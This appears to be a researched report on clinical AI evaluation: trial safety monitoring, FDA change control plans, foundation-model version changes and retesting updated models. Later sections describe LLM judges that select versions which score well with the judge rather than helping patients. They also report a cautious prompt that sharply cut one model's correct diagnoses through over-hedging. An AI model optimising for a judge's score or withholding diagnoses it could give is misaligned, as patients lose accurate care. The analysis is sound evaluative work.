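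### How a trial handles adverse events

An adverse event counts whether or not the product caused it. The trial team has to decide in advance which events to record and which to class as serious. Serious events are usually death, danger to life, admission to hospital or lasting disability. If the team waits until the results come in, it may be tempted to leave out a patient's night of observation in hospital if that patient was in the group using its product.

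The team then has to look for events rather than wait for reports. During Penda's rollout study, staff filed 12 safety reports for nearly 40,000 visits, or about 3 per 10,000. During the trial at the same company, researchers telephoned every patient and recorded 33 serious adverse events among 9,691 patients, or 34 per 10,000. The definitions differ, since staff could also report near misses and the trial counted admissions unrelated to the clinic's care. Even so, a company that relied on staff reports would probably never hear about most patients who went to hospital elsewhere.

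People outside the team should judge whether the product caused each event, because the developer has a stake in the answer. In the Penda trial, a study physician reviewed each case first, and the panel of family physicians made the final decision. The panel attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the assistant.

A trial also needs rules for stopping. In the Penda trial, an independent board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study. MASAI required radiologists using AI to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women in an early analysis, and they found about six. With a chatbot, physicians can apply a stopping rule to each conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, in which physicians watched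 every chat. They never had to stop one under the preset safety criteria, but they corrected or added to as many as six.

The AMIE study, funded by Google's parent company, took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Schaekermann (2026) announced it on Google's blog in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. A study without a comparison group can show that a clinic can run such a system under close supervision, but not that the system improved patient-physician relationships.

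CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting trials of AI, asks researchers to describe any analysis of the system's errors and how those errors were identified, or to explain why they did no such analysis. An error analysis can find dangerous output even when no patient was harmed. In the Penda trial's review of 1,000 red alerts, the panel judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 clearly so. Some patients might have been harmed if clinicians had followed all 42.

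Reviewers should sample reassuring outputs as well as warnings, because checking only red alerts cannot reveal dangers that the assistant failed to flag. In the rollout study, physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the assistant's last rating of the treatment was green. That was about half the rate in visits left red (68.1%), but still too high for clinicians to assume that a green rating meant the treatment was right.

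Agweyu and colleagues describe the assistant as safe in their summary but caution elsewhere that the trial could not detect rare severe events. Of the patients analysed, 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 70% reduction in the odds of these outcomes to a 94% increase, so the trial does not rule out a substantial rise.

### When a clinician acted on the advice

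To attribute a patient's injury to the software, reviewers would have to know what the clinician would have done without it, and even the clinician may not know. Suppose a clinician prescribes a drug that injures a patient, and the record shows that the software recommended it. The clinician might have chosen the same drug anyway. Or suppose the drug was the clinician's own bad choice and the software showed a green tick beside it. The clinician might have reconsidered if the tick had not appeared.

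Penda's rollout study had several such cases. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the assistant issued red alerts recommending oxygen. The company was not yet tracking whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and the alerts did not always display properly, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them. In three other cases, including one involving a drug that was unsafe in early pregnancy, the assistant failed to suggest a safer alternative. Korom and colleagues conclude that the assistant's advice did not actively cause harm in any reported case. This fairly describes what the assistant recommended but leaves out harm from false reassurance.

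Better records would settle some of these questions. The software can log what it displayed, when the clinician opened it and what changed afterwards. Researchers could also ask clinicians to record a plan before they see the advice, although this takes time and makes the test less like ordinary work.

Randomisation avoids much of the problem because researchers can compare the total harm in each group without deciding what caused any one injury. If 60 patients in the AI group and 30 in a control group of the same size suffer serious harm, the software or the way people use it almost certainly caused the difference, even if reviewers could defend each decision. This comparison works only when there are enough events, so for rare harms the trial still depends on reviewers' judgement of individual cases.

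### Staged release in Utah

Utah lets companies try AI prescribing on patients under supervision that loosens in stages. Its first pilot, with Doctronic, covers prescription renewals. In a second pilot, which began in October 2026, AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and beyond that they check a weekly sample.

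Starting with full supervision protects the first patients, and a low-risk condition is a sensible place to begin. But 100 cases cannot establish much about rare errors, even if physicians approve all of them:

| Cases in a row without a harmful error | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
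| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 100 clean cases, the true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as 3%. This calculation assumes that the physicians notice every error, but they see the AI's proposal before giving their own opinion, so automation bias could make them too ready to agree. They also approve the prescription before the patient has used the treatment, so they cannot detect an allergic reaction at that point. Someone has to contact patients a few weeks later to find out whether they had one.

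Physicians who check a random sample each week find rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, one of which is dangerous, and physicians check 50 at random. They have a 5% chance of checking the dangerous one each week, so they would take 20 weeks on average to find one. By then, about 20 patients would have received a dangerous prescription. Physicians would do better to also check cases with warning signs, such as an unusual photograph or a mention of pregnancy.

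Reaching a target number of patients is also not evidence of safety. A stronger design would let the company advance only if physicians had rejected fewer than a set number of prescriptions, and would move it back a stage if a serious error appeared later.

### Are trials too slow for AI?

The interval-cancer results from MASAI appeared nearly five years after the first woman joined. The Penda trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI had released several stronger models by the time the results came out in 2026. Critics argue that trials like these spend money and time evaluating software that is already out of date. Agweyu and colleagues accept part of this criticism and call their result a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such software can do.

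The criticism is strongest when a trial finds no benefit. A newer model might have prevented treatment failures that GPT-4o did not, and a clinic that rejected all such assistants because of this trial could be making a mistake. The criticism is weaker when applied to the trial's findings about clinicians, because a better model will not help much if they dismiss its warnings. Clinicians fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts, and the expert panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

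Trials can also be faster than these examples suggest. Penda's researchers enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed each for two weeks. The journal received their paper in December 2025 and accepted it in June 2026, so the delay before publication was longer than the trial. Researchers could post their main results on a public registry as soon as they have analysed them. A trial that measures interval cancers still has to wait two years for them to appear, but few language-model products need to be tested on outcomes that slow.

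The post-release monitoring that Innolitics favours cannot easily replace a comparison group. If a clinic learns that 3.8% of its patients still feel unwell after eight days, it cannot tell whether its new software helped, because it does not know what the figure would have been without the software.

A company that already plans to introduce its software gradually can get a comparison group without delaying the rollout. Penda did this when it gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest. Hospitals often start with a few wards because they lack the staff to train everyone at once. If they choose those wards by lottery and collect the same data in every ward, the rollout becomes a randomised trial at little extra cost.

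## How changes to an approved system are authorised

A trial tests one version of a product, so if the maker then retrains the model or rewrites its instructions, patients get a version the trial did not test. Many parts of a clinical AI system can change after release, and the maker does not control all of them.

| Part | Example of a change | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining on new scans | The maker, or software that retrains itself |
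| Cut-off | Alerting at 30% risk instead of 40% | The maker or the hospital |
| Prompt | Telling a chatbot to ask about pregnancy | The maker |
| Retrieved documents | A new edition of a dosing guideline | The maker, the hospital or the publisher |
| Safeguards | A stricter filter on questions about overdoses | The maker or the foundation model's supplier |
| Foundation model | Replacement by a newer version | The supplier, or the maker if it switches |
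| Connected tools | A pharmacy database with new drug codes | The maker, the hospital or the tool's owner |

Changes that take little work can have large effects. Lowering a cut-off may mean editing one number, but it could double the alerts on a ward. A chatbot that looks up doses online may give different advice as soon as the publisher revises the page, even though the developer hasn't changed the software.

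### When a change needs a new application

In the United States, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally requires a supplement to the original application. Both rules apply to improvements, so a maker that retrains its model to find more tumours may have to apply again.

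The maker first decides whether a change is big enough to need new authorisation. If it decides the change is not, it records the change in its own files and releases the update. For a 510(k) device, the FDA may not learn of the change unless an inspector reads those files.

The FDA aims to decide on a new 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting days spent waiting for the maker to respond. In 2019 the agency proposed approving makers' planned changes in advance, and it accepted the first plans for such changes as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

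### The three parts of a change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lists future changes that the maker may release without a new application. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025, and a summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), describes the same three parts. The guidance is based on binding law but is not itself binding.

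The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same version, and whether people or software will make the changes. The agency will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests limiting how far those updates can go.

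The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test cases away from the people developing the model. It compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed, as they can when each new device is cleared by comparison with an earlier one (its predicate).

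If an update fails its test, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, say, a server crashed during the test, but the maker judges the cause itself and has an interest in testing again.

The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. For example, one update might add a few false alarms by accepting images from cheaper scanners, and another might add a few more by raising sensitivity. Each increase may be tolerable alone, but together they could give radiologists more alerts than they can check.

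### What a plan may not cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also thinks that most changes to its indications for use, the conditions and patients it is for, are too hard to assess in advance. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical products:

| Product | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
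|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary-care staff | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Adding heat-sensing cameras, or offering a version to patients |
| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
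| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Raising sensitivity and adding X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The maker of the monitor discovers the new ability by accident while retraining. It may release the retrained model if the model meets the plan's targets, but it cannot advertise the prediction, because the plan has no method for testing it. The maker of the ventilator departed from its plan by not testing the new version in the way it had promised, even though that version might be excellent. If a maker departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order.

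Congress also limited the effect of plans on later products. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its product with the device as it was before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after its own 510(k) review.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the California company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Confirming the diagnosis sometimes requires a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. The FDA authorised the first version and its change control plan through the De Novo route in 2024.

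The first version of IMVARIA's software used only the scan. The second version adds a model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), a team that included IMVARIA staff, report in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* that they tested the update by running both versions on the 300 patients from the first version's main study. Of these patients, 83 had the disease. The plan required the second version to meet the original pass marks, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. It also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points against the first version.

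| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed. It found three more of the 83 patients with the disease than the earlier version did, a difference that chance could explain. Among patients whose breathing was still good, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%, so the new information did not help detect the early cases that are hardest to recognise.

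The margin was generous, since a 10-point loss from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing nearly a quarter of the patients the software used to find. The scans were also old, coming from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018. Reusing the same patients makes the two versions easy to compare, but it cannot show how the update performs on newer scanners or on the patients hospitals see now. For this reason, the FDA asks makers to explain how they will supplement or replace ageing data.

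After a new version passes the test but before it is released, the FDA expects the maker to update the label with the version's performance and describe the data behind the change. The maker also has to tell users what is different and give the new version its own device identifier. The FDA asks whether the maker has a plan for returning customers to the previous version if the update goes wrong.

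### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though published counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

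These figures are inconsistent, because 28 devices in 2024 and 22 in 2025 already add up to more than 43. Poor records may partly explain this. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

The public summaries usually outline a plan but omit details that a hospital would need. Dabek and colleagues found that 90% of them included a list of changes and 72% included all four elements the team looked for. The radiology reviewers scored summaries against the FDA's guidance, and the average score was 5 out of 8. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance, or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the model.

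Hospitals may also be slow to notice an update, because clinicians are unlikely to reread the instructions for a program they already use. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, while only 30% used direct correspondence.

### When the supplier changes the foundation model

A plan depends on the maker knowing what will change, but a company that builds a triage chatbot on someone else's foundation model may not. Hall Render notes that generative devices may evolve in ways that are hard to specify beforehand.

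The simplest protection is a pinned version, a dated release that the supplier promises not to change. Makers can usually choose one instead of a general name, which is risky in a medical product because it always points to the newest model. But suppliers retire old versions. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A maker that needed a new 510(k) clearance for the replacement could run out of time even if it applied on the first day of notice and the FDA met its 90-day target.

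A maker can negotiate a longer period. Hall Render advises companies to review their contracts for notice of updates, control over versions, rights to audit the supplier, and arrangements for when something goes wrong. A start-up that accounts for a tiny share of a supplier's sales may get only the standard terms. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The supplier could not then alter or withdraw the start-up's copy, but the start-up would have to maintain and secure the system itself.

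Even a pinned model can behave differently if the supplier changes the filters or computer systems around it. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure bugs had intermittently worsened its Claude models' replies over several weeks. Lenz points out a gap in the FDA's quality rules. They call for a maker to retest a released product after a design change, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change.

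Repeated checks can catch some of these changes. Suppose the maker of the triage chatbot sends it the same 200 emergency cases every night, and the chatbot normally gets 95% right. A fall to 85% would stand out the next morning, but a fall to 94% might take a week or more to tell apart from ordinary variation. The checks also miss any change that affects only other kinds of question. The maker should not use a sealed test set for these checks, because running them could let the supplier see the cases.

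In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls makers should use to detect and respond to a supplier's update. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering a range of requirements for changes to generative devices, from a note in the maker's records to FDA authorisation before release. After a change, the maker could rerun the benchmark tests the device passed before approval and compare the scores. This would work for a supplier's update only if the maker could test the new model before patients used it, so notice and pinned versions would still matter.

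### Would suppliers file a master file?

The FDA's proposed Foundation Model Device Master Files would be voluntary and confidential, and a device maker could cite one without reading it. According to Hall Render, a file could include the supplier's commitments about updates, along with health-care test results and performance in different groups of patients. The FDA would not be approving the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

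Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies that buy them, so it gives the recipe to the FDA.

The comparison also suggests why model suppliers might not take part. A capsule maker depends on drug companies for its sales, whereas a foundation-model supplier sells across industries and can do without sales to medical device makers. The promise of confidentiality may not fully reassure suppliers either. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025), which discusses similar files for AI models used in drug development, advises prospective filers that some information about the files becomes public.

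Suppliers would have more reason to file if device makers chose models partly by whether they had a master file, or if one file saved suppliers from answering the same questions from dozens of customers. The most useful part for patients would be a commitment to keep old versions available long enough to test a replacement. But a supplier can make that commitment in a contract without a master file, and a contract also lets the device maker enforce it.

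### Modifications under EU law

Under the EU's medical device regulation, a maker must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, where the notified body has approved the individual design, the maker also needs approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use.

The AI Act also requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file for the first assessment.

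This exception resembles the American plan, but the Act specifies much less about what the description must contain. US guidance explains in detail how makers should test each change, while in Europe more would depend on what a particular notified body accepts. Under the Act, a customer such as a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

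The Commission's December 2025 proposal could stop these rules from applying directly to medical devices. It would also let manufacturers agree change control plans with their notified bodies under device law, which would bring the European system closer to the American one.

### Letting developers test their own updates

The main criticism of change control plans is that the developer judges its own updates. It chooses the test cases, runs the test and decides whether the update passed. The FDA does not see the result before patients are exposed. If the developer later applies for a different change, it gives the FDA a summary of the updates so far, but the agency does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

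Requiring a new application for each update would solve only part of this problem. The maker would still run the test, as it does for most first applications, and the FDA would review its report. When the FDA doesn't require a new application, it gives up that review, but in return the maker must commit to its methods and pass marks before it has any results.

Supporters of plans say that changes are delayed without them. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. If a fault seriously harms two patients a week, 26 patients will be harmed during a 13-week review of the correction. The argument is weaker for updates that only add convenience, and for faults caused by the previous update, because the maker can go back to the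 earlier version while it waits. Most AI devices do not have a plan, so their makers already manage without one, either by applying again or by making only changes they consider minor.

An outside test could take less time than an FDA review. An independent evaluator that already held a sealed test set could run a new version of an image reader on it in days and report whether the new version met the plan's pass marks. The FDA could require this test in the modification protocol for high-risk devices, and could let makers release urgent corrections first and have them tested immediately afterwards. If updates were frequent, the evaluator would need a steady supply of new cases to keep the test set sealed.

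*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes, more narrowly, that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update made under a plan if a language model helped to select it. A company may generate several versions of a product and have a model, acting as judge, pick the best one. The chosen version may be better at scoring well with the judge than at helping patients. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is at an early stage (19 of its 66 references are preprints) and that nobody has tested whether the requirement is feasible. But the FDA's guidance sets no standard for validating these judges, so a maker could currently write a plan in which a language model both selects the update and grades it.

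## Why an updated system is hard to retest

Evaluators usually test an update by running both versions on the same patients and applying a non-inferiority test. The update passes if the confidence interval for the difference in performance excludes a loss as large as a preset margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points of sensitivity, an update would pass if the interval ran from a loss of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.2, even though it is almost certainly worse than the old version. An update could also fail when the two versions may be equally good, because the interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 3.

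Patients on whom both versions are right, or both wrong, do not affect the difference, so the size of the test depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on a share d of sick patients and the margin is m, the evaluator needs about this many sick patients:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ m²

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing an update that is worse by the full margin. The 0.842 gives an update exactly as good as the old version an 80% chance of passing. If the versions disagree on 10% of sick patients, the test needs about 1,550 sick patients for a 2-point margin and about 250 for a 5-point margin. A company with few patients therefore has a reason to choose a wide margin. The maker of Fibresolve, the lung-scan software, had 83 patients with the disease and used a 10-point margin.

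### Small losses that add up

A product can lose accuracy in small steps over successive updates, as a chain of predicates can. If each update lowers sensitivity by 1 point and the evaluator compares it only with the previous version, each is likely to pass a large enough test with a 2-point margin. After ten updates, sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 80%. Comparing each update with the original as well would probably stop the decline at the second update, when the total loss reaches 2 points.

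Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They had an imaginary company repeatedly propose new versions and applied six policies for deciding which to approve. Policies that compared versions required a new one to be within 5 points of the old on both sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one.

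In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The company alternated which measure got worse, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, each version was 4 points better than the last approved one.

| Policy | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rise then swings | Average sensitivity, steady large gains |
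|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Falls until the software is useless | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, on an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| The same, with extra budget for proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

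When performance declined slowly, comparing each update only with the previous version let sensitivity fall by 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented this, but once the product had improved, a later version could lose most of the improvement and still beat the original. The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. This limits both problems, but a product could still decline gradually from its best version back towards its first.

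The error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over any 15 rounds of proposals. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. A company that constantly submits new versions has less of the budget for each one, so each needs stronger evidence to pass.

This protection delays good updates. In another simulation, the company simply retrained its model as data accumulated, and nearly every version was better than the last. Approving every version gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, compared with 82.5% under the error budget. A regulator might reasonably choose a looser policy if it knew beforehand that most updates would be good.

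The budget also assumes that patients stay much the same. Feng and colleagues tested a case in which the better of two versions changed over time. Average sensitivity under the budget was 68.7%, lower than the 71.2% from never updating. They suggest that experts could review the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

### Twenty attempts at one test

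If an unacceptable update has a 5% chance of passing, a company that submits 20 such updates has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one approved, provided that the tests are independent. They are roughly independent if each update is tested on new patients. If the same patients are reused, similar updates tend to pass or fail together, which makes it less likely that at least one unacceptable update will pass. But a company that learns its results can adjust the next update to suit those patients.

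The evaluator can correct for the number of attempts by dividing the 5% among them. With 20 attempts, each candidate gets a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, and the test in the earlier example needs 3,330 sick patients instead of about 1,550. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a refinement of this method, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, for the tests within their evaluation of risk scores. This correction applies the strictest standard to the clearest result and relaxes the standard step by step for the others.

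Only attempts at the evaluator's own test make the next one less reliable, so the company can try hundreds of versions on its own data without affecting it.

### How a sealed test set wears out

Suppose a company has 20 versions of a product, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and an evaluator scores them all on the same 385 sick patients. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will average about 93% by chance alone. The version with that score is no more sensitive than the others, so if the company releases it and advertises 93%, a test on new patients will probably show about 90%.

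A test set can start to wear out even if the developer never sees the cases. If the evaluator reports that a version missed several elderly patients, the developer can reasonably work on that weakness, but the same test set no longer independently measures whether the work succeeded. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* argues that rotating cases in and out does not solve this by itself. Release decisions need either cases that played no part in choosing the candidate version or a protocol, fixed beforehand, that limits how much the developer learns from each test. An evaluator that reports only a pass or a fail reveals far less than one that returns a list of errors.

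A thyroid study shows how a retest can lose its independence. Doctors in Mainz compared an ultrasound program's risk ratings of thyroid nodules with a human assessor's. According to *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, the manufacturer then improved the program using data from several sources, including Mainz. The doctors ran the new version on their saved scans and on scans from 23 new patients, and it rated 210 of 227 nodules correctly (about 93%). Most of those nodules came from patients whose scans may have helped to train the update. The new patients gave a fairer test. The program's rating matched the assessor's for 32 of their 33 nodules, but 33 nodules are too few to rule out an error rate above 10%.

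### When a judge steers development

If a company uses a language model to judge its system's output and keeps whichever prompt gets the highest grade, it also selects for errors that the judge misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* gives the example of an AI scribe, which drafts notes from a conversation between doctor and patient. The scribe leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's marking scheme has no item for follow-up instructions, the note can pass, and the company may keep the prompt that produced it.

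Adding the item may not be enough. The paper cites research in which eight judge designs detected false additions to notes well but could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed. It also cites an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A company that changes its judge between product versions may therefore mistake a difference between judges for a change in the product.

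In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident answers without enough information. It told them to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if the evidence was insufficient. Four models each answered 300 questions with an ordinary prompt and with the cautious one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano judged 49.3% of the ordinary answers and 24.7% of the cautious ones to be unsafely overconfident. But on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%.

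| Model | Overconfident, ordinary prompt | Overconfident, cautious prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |

A company that looked only at overconfidence would have adopted the prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash, even though the model's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%. The prompt seems to be a good change for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the same prompt could become harmful if a company later switched models.

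The size of the measured benefit also depended on which model graded the answers. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the fall in overconfidence was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Two clinicians reviewed answers that GPT-5.4-nano had graded unsafe and Sonnet had graded safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 they could judge. The exact size of the fall in correct diagnoses is also uncertain, because it is based on a single model's grading, which clinicians have not checked.

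*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that the judge guiding a change should never supply the only evidence for it. Its alternative has four main parts:

- Evaluators compare the new version directly with the one it would replace, on cases that nobody used in development.
- The assessors had no part in building the judge or choosing the candidate, and they do not know which version wrote an answer or how the judge scored it.
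- The company fixes the criteria for acceptance beforehand, and evaluators assess harms and failures in particular groups of patients separately.
- The company also fixes rollback criteria, so that it withdraws the update if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores have risen.

According to the paper, a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release would be enough for a narrow, low-risk change, but a change that is broad, risky and hard to reverse needs a prospective study.

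### New errors behind a better average

Two versions of a system that each get 900 of 1,000 cases right may make the same 100 errors, or they may share none, in which case the new version fails on 100 cases that the old one got right. A non-inferiority test that compares only average accuracy cannot distinguish these updates, but they may affect clinicians differently. A doctor who has learned that a score is reliable for elderly patients may stop checking it for them, and will then miss new errors in that group.

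In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Accepting everything also earned nothing on average, so players made money only by learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong.

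After 75 of 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced no new kinds of error, players earned more. When the updated AI made errors on objects that the old version had got right, players did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at the scan, the players could not judge the objects for themselves. The effect may therefore be smaller for experienced clinicians and larger for staff who depend on the software because they lack the training to check it.

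For risk scores, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a measure that does not depend on a cut-off. They pair each patient who has the outcome with each who does not. Among the pairs that the old model ranked correctly, they count the share that the new model also ranks correctly. This share can be as low as

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

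If an update raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, the formula gives a minimum of 81%, so the new model could reverse almost one in five of the old model's correct rankings despite its higher AUROC. Ötles and colleagues also trained models to preserve the old model's correct rankings. In a test on predicting deaths in hospital, this raised the share of rankings preserved by about 2 percentage points without significantly lowering the AUROC.

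A mammography study shows the same exchange of errors in a commercial product. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 past screening examinations from Norway. Version 1.7 is the one that radiologists used in Sweden's MASAI trial. The AUROC for all cancers rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The researchers also counted how many cancers got the top risk score of 10:

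| Cancers | Scored 10 by version 1.7 | Scored 10 by version 2.1 | Gained the top score | Lost the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

In MASAI, a mammogram that scored 10 went to two radiologists instead of one. Under that rule, the update would add a second reader for 81 of these cancers and remove one for 35. That is an improvement overall, but for interval cancers, those that screening missed, the totals were 90 and 89. An evaluator who saw only those totals would conclude that almost nothing had changed, although the versions disagreed on 47 of the 200 women. The new version also lowered the score of three cancers that both radiologists had rated at least moderately suspicious, so not all the cancers that would lose a second reader were subtle.

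An update can also change what a score means. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested tuberculosis software on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka, without giving its developers access to the images. Version 7 of CAD4TB was much better than version 6 at separating people with and without the disease, with an AUROC of 0.903 against 0.823. But a clinic that kept its old cut-off of 60 would have seen sensitivity fall from 92% to 88%. To get about 90% sensitivity, the clinic would have needed a cut-off of 62 with version 6 and 50 with version 7. Qin and colleagues call for an independent centre to test new versions quickly, because companies release them worldwide faster than researchers publish evaluations.

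Knowing in advance which patients an update will harm would help with retesting. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signs that an update would break a correct answer, using small language models and general rather than medical questions. On one set of programming problems, each update broke between 17 and 40 solutions that the old version had got right. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but other signs worked better for harder mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. For a medical product, this would mean maintaining and testing two versions at once.

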